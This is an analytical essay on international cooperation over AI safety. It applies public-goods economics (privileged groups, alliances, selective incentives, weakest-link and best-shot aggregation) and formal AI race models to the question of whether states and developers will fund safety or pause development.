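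The condition can be extended to states that differ in exposure and size. Halving a state's exposure changes its self-interest as much as halving the risk, which in Jones's results lowers the best level of spending from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP. Once exposure falls to somewhere between a quarter and a third, the state should spend nothing. Size affects ξ. Jones uses American figures, and a year's GDP would buy much less safety in a country with an economy a tenth the size. The product would fall well below 1, so that country should spend nothing even if it were fully exposed. On these numbers, perhaps only the United States, China and the European Union acting as one would pay for prevention out of self-interest alone.

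### Why a large state pays too little

A privileged group gets some of the public good, but usually not enough. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to a United States government that counts only American lives, which leaves out 96 per cent of the people it would protect. Such a government should refuse to pay for the measure alone, although it would be a bargain for a coalition that split the cost.

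Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, show why the burden also falls unevenly. They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which benefit from each other's armies. Big Atlantis values defence more and would buy more of it alone. Once it has, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have paid for, so in the simplest version of the model it buys none. NATO's figures for 1964 fit this pattern fairly well. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, while Belgium spent 3.7 per cent, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across the 14 members, larger economies tended to spend a larger share (rank correlation 0.49).

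The United States would not have gained much by threatening to withdraw its forces from the alliance, because its allies knew it valued the alliance's forces too highly to do so. Such threats would also do little for a state known to benefit from funding AI safety even if it were the only one paying, because other governments could count on it to pay.

Portugal was an exception. It was NATO's second-poorest member per head after Turkey, but it spent 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was raising forces to suppress the independence movement in Angola, and that these forces could also add to the alliance's strength even though their purpose was purely national. They conclude that such private benefits reduce the shortage of the public good. An alliance whose members distrust one another may even have larger forces than one whose members don't, since each member arms partly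 against its allies. With frontier AI, the largest private benefits come from building powerful systems rather than from making them safe, so distrust between governments is more likely to add to the danger than to reduce it.

### Paying for safety and racing anyway

A state that gains from paying for safety may still gain from racing. Suppose a hasty step in AI development would bring the United States $5 trillion in profit and military advantage but make human extinction 0.1 percentage points more likely, an added risk that costs Americans $3.4 trillion. Suppose also that a safety package would lower the risk by the same amount for $0.4 trillion. The table gives the net gain to the United States in trillions of dollars, with the change in risk in brackets.

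| | Does not race | Races |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not buy the package** | 0 (no change) | 1.6 (0.1 points higher) |
| **Buys the package** | 3.0 (0.1 points lower) | 4.6 (no change) |

The United States does best by buying the $400 billion safety package and racing. The race adds as much risk as the package removes, so the world is as dangerous as before. People in other countries, who receive little of the $5 trillion, get no benefit from the package.

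Larger risks should deter a large state more, provided that holding back would remove the danger. A step that added a full percentage point of risk would cost Americans $34 trillion, more than a year of US GDP, and a gain of $5 trillion could not justify it. But if a rival will take a similar step and create nine tenths of the same risk anyway, American restraint lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point. That reduction is worth $3.4 trillion, less than the $5 trillion gain, so the United States still races.

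We can't tell from Jones's results whether a state should race, because his model has one representative person, takes the development of AI as given and contains no rival. But he notes that the actions of AI laboratories have huge effects on other people, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax would charge those who create the risk. It would also make racing slightly less profitable, whereas funding safety research from general taxation would not.

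Shulman and Thornley accept that competing companies and nations may cut corners in a race to build advanced AI. They add that the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. A high willingness to pay for safety among Americans in general does not protect against that developer. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about the great powers. As a privileged group, these powers might supply safety standards while keeping their technological advantages, but they could still contribute to a race by acting separately.

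Shulman and Thornley think the world spends less than $100 million a year on preventing AI catastrophes, based on an estimate for 2020. The privileged-group argument is good evidence that large states should fund much more safety research than that, but it gives little reason to expect them to give up anything valuable.

### Making safety the price of admission

States can reserve trade, chips and market access for other states that contribute to safety. Olson calls such rewards and punishments selective incentives, because they apply to individual members instead of the whole group. An incentive works only if it is worth more to a member than that member's share of the cost.

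In the earlier example of ten states, each state's effort at prevention costs it 9 and is worth 4 to it. All ten would contribute if the penalty for staying out were more than 5. If each had a shield that reduced the value of an effort to 2, the penalty would have to exceed 7. A state that would also lose a private gain of 20 by holding back would need a penalty of more than 25, or more than 27 with the shield. An incentive that is strong enough for most states may therefore be far too weak for a leader in AI.

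The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful agreement of this type. It barred members from buying the chemicals from non-members, and later rules covered goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its markets and suppliers. Poorer countries received extra time to switch and, from 1990, money to cover the cost. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

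Circumstances greatly favored the treaty. Few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. American officials had also calculated that cutting the chemicals would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if no other country did the same, so the treaty began with something close to a privileged group. By contrast, a state that gave up frontier AI would have no obvious substitute.

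The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible because customs officers could not tell such goods from others. AI products pose the same difficulty. A translation or an engineering design does not show whether the model's developer followed safety rules, so a ban would depend on inspecting developers rather than checking goods at the border.

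In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club that avoids this problem by penalising countries instead of products. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, no stable coalition formed without a penalty, but small tariffs drew in most regions when the carbon price was moderate. At the highest carbon prices he tried, the tariffs were too weak to hold a large club together. Members must also be willing to accept retaliation and the higher prices that the tariff imposes on their own consumers. They would need to change international trade law or risk breaking it.

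In 2023, Robert Trager, who co-wrote the paper with Blomquist and colleagues, and others proposed something similar for AI. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators enforced agreed safety standards. Certified countries could refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and withhold specialised chips from those countries. The Venice statement's proposal to make market access conditional on safety standards follows the same principle. Both plans need standards that inspectors can check, and enough large markets among the members that losing access to them would hurt.

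Chips are a promising incentive because so few companies can make them. Stanford HAI reports that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China can't easily replace foreign supplies, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. But exclusion is incomplete, because chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power.

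An incentive also has to be available to those who earn it. The United States restricts chip exports largely to preserve its lead, and a Chinese laboratory can't regain access by adopting better safety practices. The controls therefore give the laboratory no reason to improve safety and a strong reason to want Chinese chips. To turn the controls into a selective incentive, the US government would have to promise chips to developers that met a safety standard, and the Chinese government would have to believe the promise.

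The United States is harder to influence. It has most of the computing power, and other countries have little to offer it or withhold from it. Taiwan could in theory withhold chips, but it relies on American support for its defence. The European Union could close its market to American models that failed a safety test, though this would do some harm to European companies that use them. A club without the United States could therefore put some pressure on American developers, but probably not enough to outweigh what they gain from staying ahead.

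Olson noticed that labour unions call for solidarity among all workers while limiting entry to their own trades, because they want political support from everyone and high wages for a few. An American-led AI club would have the same problem with China. It would need China as a member to keep the world safe, but membership would have to include access to chips, which the other members would rather China did not have.

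## Whose effort decides whether the world is safe

An American-led AI club would need China as a member only if carelessness in China could undo everyone else's precautions. If safety depended on the world's total spending on it, the members could make up for China by spending more. If it depended on one technical breakthrough, one member could make it alone.

Economists call the way separate efforts combine to produce a good its aggregation rule. This is separate from excludability, which concerns who gets a good, or suffers a harm, once it exists. A company's internal network is closed to outsiders, so its security is a club good, but one employee with a weak password can let in an intruder who harms everybody on it. Developing a new vaccine depends on the most successful laboratory, whether or not that laboratory then patents it. So even if a loss of control would harm every country, it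 doesn't follow that every country has to act to prevent it.

### The island of dikes

In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so a resident who builds higher than the least careful neighbour gains nothing. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer set two other rules beside that one. If *x*ᵢ is the effort of state *i* and *X* is the supply that everyone receives, the three rules are:

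- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

If three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, supply is 16 under summation, 2 under weakest link and 9 under best shot. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also gave a formula for cases between summation and weakest link. It ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

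*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Giving every effort a weight of 1 produces summation, while giving the smallest effort a weight of 1 and the rest 0 produces weakest link. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, applied from the smallest effort to the largest, the three states above supply 2 + 2.5 + 1.8 = 6.3. An extra unit of effort from the least careful state then adds five times as much as one from the most careful.

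The rule changes how much free riding to expect. In the earlier case of two states, each unit of safety cost 10, and successive units were worth 12, 8, 6 and 4 to each state. A state acting alone bought one unit, though three were worth buying for the pair. A unit that one state bought served both, as it does under summation or best shot. Under weakest link, both states have to buy every unit, so each level of safety costs the pair 20. The first level is worth 24 to them and the second only 16, so they should stop after one. Each state is willing to buy exactly one unit if the other does, because it gets no safety if it buys none.

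Hirshleifer therefore expected the shortage to be mildest under weakest link and worst under best shot. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) supported the theory.

A weakest-link good instead requires states to trust one another. Suppose joining an effort costs each state 1, and each gains 2 only if all of them join. A state should join if it thinks the others are more likely than not to all join. If there are nine others deciding independently, each must be about 93 per cent likely to join for the chance that they all do to exceed one half.

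Under weakest link, safety also requires every state to care enough. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the three rules to the chance that a computer system keeps working. Under summation and best shot, reliability depends on whoever has the most to gain relative to their costs, and everyone else free rides. Under weakest link, it depends on whoever has the least. Suppose a fully exposed state would choose an effort of 10 if the result were up to it alone, and a well-shielded state would choose 3. The world gets 10 under summation or best shot, but only 3 under weakest link. Shielding one state can therefore lower everyone's safety under weakest link, even if no other state has changed its mind about the danger.

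Varian's results also bear on the lawsuits against AI developers. In the weakest-link case, where the smallest effort decides the outcome, making one party pay for every failure doesn't generally work, because a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Varian shows that a negligence rule does work, in which the court sets a level of care and charges only a party that fell below it.

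### The wall across the middle

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that Anarchia is a poor example of the rule it is meant to illustrate. Suppose the island is a square and two residents own half each. They need dikes along all four sides, so each builds two sides' worth. But a resident who distrusts the neighbour can also build a dike across the middle, making three sides' worth in all. The neighbour can use the middle dike too and needs only two more sides. The pair then build five sides instead of four, which is wasteful, but the distrustful resident stays dry whatever the neighbour does.

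The middle dike is a shield in the sense used earlier. Aggregation and excludability are separate questions, but a party that can wall off a harm no longer faces a weakest-link problem for that harm. A state that keeps its power grid and water pumps offline has built something like the middle dike, which may protect it from a disaster in a neighbouring country. No such dike can protect a state from human extinction, so the weakest-link rule applies in full if any developer could cause extinction.

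### Five types of good, and what each asks of a treaty

Barrett applied these rules to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts global public goods into five types, adding mutual restraint (countries not doing something) and coordination (countries doing the same thing).

| Type | Example | What states have to agree on | Is enforcement hard? |
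|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort (best shot) | Deflecting an asteroid | What to do, and who pays | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Minimum standards for everyone | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort (summation) | Slowing climate change | How much each state does | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | What nobody may do | Yes |
| Coordination | Design standards for oil tankers | Which standard to use | No, once enough states take part |

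Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes best shot, summation and weakest link as a spectrum, from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. Anomaly adds that even the supply of best-shot goods can fall short, because leaders would rather another capable country paid. This partly reconciles Barrett, who thinks best-shot goods are likely to be supplied, with Hirshleifer, who expected them to have the worst shortages. An asteroid mission is all or nothing, so a privileged group will probably carry it out. Such a group usually supplies some, but not enough, of a good that comes in varying amounts, like safety research.

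The eradication of smallpox shows that a weakest-link good can be provided. The disease had to disappear from every country, including some that could not afford to eliminate it. According to Barrett's chapter, eradication took about $98 million in international assistance and afterwards saved the United States alone about $150 million a year. Rich countries had good reason to pay for elimination in poorer ones, yet their voluntary contributions were miserly and the programme nearly failed. Because no state can count on the others to stop a bioterrorist attack, Barrett also expects states to spend too little on prevention and too much on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A state that doubts its rivals' care with AI has the same reason to prefer shielding itself from harm to preventing it.

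A single country can undermine mutual restraint, just as it can undermine disease eradication, but usually for a different reason. A poor country may want to eliminate smallpox but lack the money, so supplying doctors and vaccines solves the problem. A country that breaks a weapons ban has the money and expects to gain from breaking it. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure in AI, writing that governments may face a harder choice between safety measures and speed if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures.

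In Barrett's typology, restraint needs no financing, since not testing a bomb is free. That doesn't apply well to frontier AI, where restraint is costly and a state might well ask to be paid for it.

### Where Grace and Blomquist disagree

Grace's *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016) is an early application of Barrett's types to AI. It considers a future in which governments control the development of superintelligence. Grace treats the technical problem, building a system that has the right values and stays under control, as a single best effort, like asteroid defence. One country could solve it for everyone, and Grace thinks some country would probably make a substantial attempt if there were no race. But a government that succeeded might keep the benefits for its own citizens, or for its leader's allies. Preventing this would take mutual restraint, another of Barrett's types. Fear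 that another government would keep the benefits could also start a race in which countries neglect the technical problem. Grace suggests that a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, perhaps supported by a treaty, might help.

Blomquist and colleagues use three of the five types. They treat a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should) or in robustness as a possible best shot, which agrees with Grace. They treat basic safety and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, and jointly writing standards for safety assessments as an aggregate effort, which has to include enough countries that developers can't escape by moving to one with laxer rules.

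The disagreement is about where the danger comes from once somebody has a good safety method. Grace worries about a capable government that builds the system successfully and keeps it for itself, so Grace's list has no weakest link. Blomquist and colleagues leave out mutual restraint because they worry about a country that builds carelessly for lack of skill or will. A careless developer could cause the disaster in either scenario, so Grace's list is incomplete for loss of control. But the three types that Blomquist and colleagues use don't cover a developer that could be careful and chooses speed, which needs a reason to hold back more than it needs help with monitoring.

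Their example of standards also fits awkwardly under aggregate effort. Agreeing on a common test is a fairly easy coordination problem. But if a developer can move to the one country that ignores the test, the laxest country determines how much the standard achieves, and more effort from the others will not make up for it.

Polio shows how these types fit together better than asteroids do. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed vaccines in the United States with money from an American charity, and the whole world could then use them. Eradicating the disease still depends on the last country where it survives. Similarly, discovering a method that reliably kept AI under control would be a best shot, but if any developer could cause a disaster, the method would protect the world only once the least careful developer used it.

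### Every developer or only the winner

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this issue with two formulas. Developers buy computing power and divide it between improving their systems' performance and making them safer. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. A disaster harms every developer, whoever causes it.

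Let σᵢ be the chance that developer *i*'s system is safe. If every developer can cause a disaster independently, the world avoids one only if they all do:

*S* = σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σₙ.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, each developer's safety counts in proportion to *q*ᵢ, its chance of winning:

*S* = *q*₁σ₁ + *q*₂σ₂ + … + *q*ₙσₙ.

Suppose three developers have systems that are safe with probability 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and their chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table also includes the weakest-link and best-shot cases for comparison.

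| Rule | Chance of no disaster | If the least safe rises from 0.80 to 0.90 | If the safest becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer can cause a disaster | 0.752 | 0.846 | 0.760 |
| Weakest link | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | 0.940 | 0.960 | 0.945 |
| Best shot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For the same developers, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 4 if any of them can cause it, and 1 in 100 if the outcome depends only on the safest developer ("best shot"). If any developer can cause a disaster, improving the least safe one raises the chance of a safe outcome by about 9 percentage points, while perfecting the safest raises it by less than 1.

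Helping the least safe developer first does more good, mainly because that developer has more room to improve. Under the product rule, one percentage point of extra safety at the least safe developer adds 0.94 points to the world's safety, and one point at the safest adds 0.76. Those gains are not very different, but the safest developer has only one point left to gain. If the last few points of safety are also the most expensive, as they often are in engineering, the case for helping the least safe developer first is even stronger.

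Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if failures are independent, which they may not be if developers use similar methods, but this makes little difference in the example. The chance of no disaster is 0.74 if the failures never overlap and 0.80, the weakest-link figure, if they overlap as much as possible, so that a safer developer fails only when every less safe one does too.

The winner-only figure depends much more on who is likely to win. Skipping safety work saves time and computing power, so the least careful developer might be the most likely to win. If the chances of winning are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the chance of no disaster falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

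Jensen and colleagues find that the choice of formula can reverse policy advice. They ask which of two developers a government should help with cheaper computing power when one is more worried than the other about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried developer is better, at least when the two disagree enough. If either can cause a disaster, that advice no longer holds in general, probably because the less worried developer remains dangerous even when it loses.

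They find a similar split when one developer is better at raising performance. Under the winner-only rule, helping the stronger developer is safer unless better performance makes safety much easier. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the stronger one is safer only when better performance makes safety hard enough. Otherwise, helping the weaker one is safer, because it might cut corners if it fell further behind. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values rather than proving these results mathematically, and the subsidies they compare are moderate.

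### The leader as the weakest link

The weakest link in AI safety need not be a backward or obscure developer. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms share a risk of disaster that depends only on how far the more capable one is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research progresses. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the firms' capabilities and *X* is the threshold, the risk depends on

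*D* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) − *X*,

and it is zero when *D* is zero or less. Suppose the firms are at 10 and 8 and the threshold is at 7, so that *D* is 3. The follower can advance to 9 without adding any danger, whereas every step by the leader adds some.

The formula takes the maximum danger, so it is the opposite of best shot. The firm furthest beyond the threshold determines everyone's safety, just as the lowest dike does on Anarchia. In the model, the leader's restraint matters most until the follower catches up, and then both have to hold back. The model suits a danger that comes from capability alone. If a firm's carelessness also matters, a follower at 8 with poor security could be more dangerous than a careful leader at 10.

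### What would change the rule

The rule that best describes AI can change over time, and depends mostly on how many developers can build a dangerous system. If each developer's system is safe with probability 0.95 and any of them can cause a disaster, the world's chance of avoiding one is 0.86 with three developers, 0.60 with ten and 0.36 with twenty. If only the developer that wins the race can cause one, the chance stays at 0.95 however many compete. The product rule, which multiplies the developers' probabilities together, therefore fits AI better as dangerous capabilities spread through published models, stolen models or cheaper training. Adding careful developers then doesn't help unless they replace or restrain careless ones.

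How much a partial agreement can achieve depends on whose safety effort matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading American companies signed in September 2026, committing them to safety controls and audits. If only the winner's effort matters and one of the six is almost sure to win, the accord covers nearly all of the danger. But Gan's model assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. On that assumption, a competent developer outside the accord adds to the danger even if it has no hope of winning.

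Defence by safer AI would make the world's safety depend less on the least careful developer. If a single well-designed system could find and stop any rogue one, the world would be safe as long as one developer succeeded in building it, which would make safety a best-shot public good. Boaz Barak argues that aligned systems can restrain the others. This is closer to summation, because the defenders pool their computing power against the attackers. Both rules hold only if the defenders protect everyone and not just their owners.

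A flaw that developers share matters far more under best shot than under the product rule. Suppose any one of the three developers above could stop a disaster if its own system was safe. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 in 10,000. If whatever makes the safest system fail also makes the other two fail, the probability is 1 in 100. Anyone relying on safer AI for defence should therefore want the defending systems to be built by different methods.

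The winner-only rule applies only if the winner has a decisive lead, one large enough to stop others from building dangerous systems. Otherwise the losers keep building and the product rule applies again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft or cyberattacks, or even the threat of them, can make such a lead harder to achieve, though it says this is not conclusive because developers may use AI to secure their systems. The eventual losers could also cause a disaster before anyone wins, and a race that lasts for years gives them many chances to do so.

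Even if a decisive lead reduced the number of dangerous developers to one, the hope of gaining that lead could make the developer less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the three-developer example, the world would be safer with one developer than with all three only if that developer's own chance of being safe stayed above 0.75. A developer that took a 30 per cent risk to win would have a 0.7 chance of being safe, leaving the world worse off than if all three had kept building.

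### When a state gains from its rival's safety

Rivals have most reason to cooperate if each gains when the other becomes safer. That requires a harm that the state cannot escape and a rule under which the rival's effort matters. Suppose again that a state could lose 800 in a disaster, and that its rival is the least safe of the three developers. The table shows how much the state gains if the rival's safety rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

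| Rule | Fall in the chance of disaster | Worth to a fully exposed state | Worth to a state that is a quarter exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer can cause a disaster | 0.094 | 75 | 19 |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | 0.020 | 16 | 4 |
| Best shot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the improvement costs 10, both states would pay for it themselves under the product rule. Under the winner-only rule, only the fully exposed state would. Under best shot, neither would, even though the harm is just as non-excludable. The state would care very much that somebody succeeded, but it would do better to spend the money on the most promising developer. (It also has to count whatever advantage the rival gains from the help.)

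Under summation, where safety depends on total effort, states have a weaker shared interest. A unit of effort by a rival is as good as one at home, so each state welcomes the other's contribution but is tempted to free ride. If a shielded state drops out, the others can replace its contribution. Under the product rule, they cannot. A shielded state that builds dangerous systems then has little reason to be careful, and its exposed neighbours have to pay it, pressure it or live with the risk.

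The winner-only rule gives rivals mixed motives. If a disaster would reach everyone, a state that expects to lose the race has good reason to give the leader its best safety technique. But both still want to win, and the winner can exclude others from the gains. Grace fears that a government might keep these gains for itself, and a treaty to prevent that would have to divide something each side would prefer to have whole.

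Rivals have no shared interest in preventing a harm that falls only on the winner. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a game in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development brings a higher payoff but adds to the risk of a setback, which only a company that wins or ties for first place can suffer. A losing company has no reason to warn the leader about a flaw, and might be better off if the leader never found it.

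## What models of AI races conclude when the disaster is shared

Most formal models of AI races assume that a disaster ruins every player equally, no matter who wins or who causes it. The papers usually state this assumption in one line of the list of payoffs, and few defend it. Players' behavior still differs between models that share it. In some, the prospect of a shared disaster can lead rivals to hold back, while in another it doesn't change what they do, however terrible the disaster would be.

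### Enmity and the first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster happens, so only the winner can cause one.

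A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *h*, where *h* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's safe win.

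Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that a payoff of 0 for everyone implies that the disaster affects all firms equally. They suggest this might happen if the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology. Such a ban could cost every developer its profits, but it would not make the disaster's damage equal across the countries where they operate.

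Enmity creates danger because it gives the team in second place a reason to lower its safety. Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to *s* − 0.3. Overtaking is then worth *s* − 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *h*)*s*, where *h* is the level of enmity. The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than 0.3/*h*. At an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40 per cent, and at 0.3 or less the leader can be completely safe and still win.

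The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
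| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. The teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, because they then can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which also assumes a disaster affecting all states, shows that states compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability. In that model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race.

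The level of enmity between real states is debatable. A government that expects a victorious rival to dominate it might rank losing close to catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a model that treats losing and catastrophe as equally bad, but describes this as probably unrealistic because states would likely prefer "to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise restricts its model to enmities below 1. Both papers are surely right if the disaster is extinction. A permanent loss of control that left people alive is a harder case, since a government might see little difference between rule by machines and rule by its enemy.

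Lower enmity may not always help, either. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot stay out of the race. If states can instead agree not to race, lower enmity could make them more tempted to break the agreement, because losing the race that followed would seem less bad.

### When would both states pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each either race or pause, and a pause lasts long enough to make development completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

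The model has four other variables:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measures the disaster on the same scale, so each state gets −*C* if it happens.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is high when the capability gap says little about who will win.

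Let *P* be a state's chance of winning, *s* the probability that its own system would be safe and *t* the probability that its rival's would be. Its expected payoff is

*P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*)[*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*].

The same *C* applies to both states, whichever one wins. Roussel and colleagues call it a "public cost" because a loss of control threatens both the developer and its rival.

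They base the 15 per cent on expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale, although median forecasts for human extinction are often nearer 5 per cent. These forecasts are about AI in general and don't compare a hasty developer with a careful one, so the 15 per cent is a judgement about how much racing adds to the risk.

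Whether a state pauses depends on what it expects its rival to do. If *r* is the risk from racing and *P* is now the state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, it will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − exp(−*r*/σ))(1 − *P*) − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(exp(*r*/σ) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9, so a disaster only slightly worse than defeat doesn't stop the race. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds".

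| World | Stable outcome | *C* if the states are evenly matched | *C* if the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

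In the Trust world, each state wants to pause if the other does but fears being the only one to pause. Diplomacy can help, because neither state gains from cheating once it believes the other will pause. Subversion is harder to resolve, because the frontrunner can be careful and still probably win, while the laggard can hope to win only by cutting corners.

The thresholds are sensitive to the other variables. For evenly matched states, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage is lowered to 0.7, or to 0.8 and 2.2 if σ is raised to 0.2 instead. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, they would be 2.9 and 5.2. A smaller risk deters less, but in this model taking it also adds less speed.

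Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would move the world towards a stable pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the network of national safety institutes that governments began to set up that year. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Also, *C* in the model is relative to the value of winning. If governments now value superintelligence more as well as fear it more, the ratio may not have changed.

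### Racing, pacing and hidden capabilities

The states in that model choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The hazard rate, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and the firms' top speed is 1. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

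A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. Firms that race always develop at top speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind develops at top speed to catch up, while the leader may go somewhat further and then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, they advance only as fast as the research does.

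Two cutoffs for the hazard determine which of these strategies are stable. The first, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is how much faster both firms' profits grow when they race together than when they pace together. The second, (1 − *g*)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is larger because its rival keeps advancing. If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard to compare with them is an average over the whole race, weighted towards the near future.

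- Below 0.5, only racing is stable.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The middle region resembles the Trust world. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16 per cent more if both paced than if both raced. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by continuing to race. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

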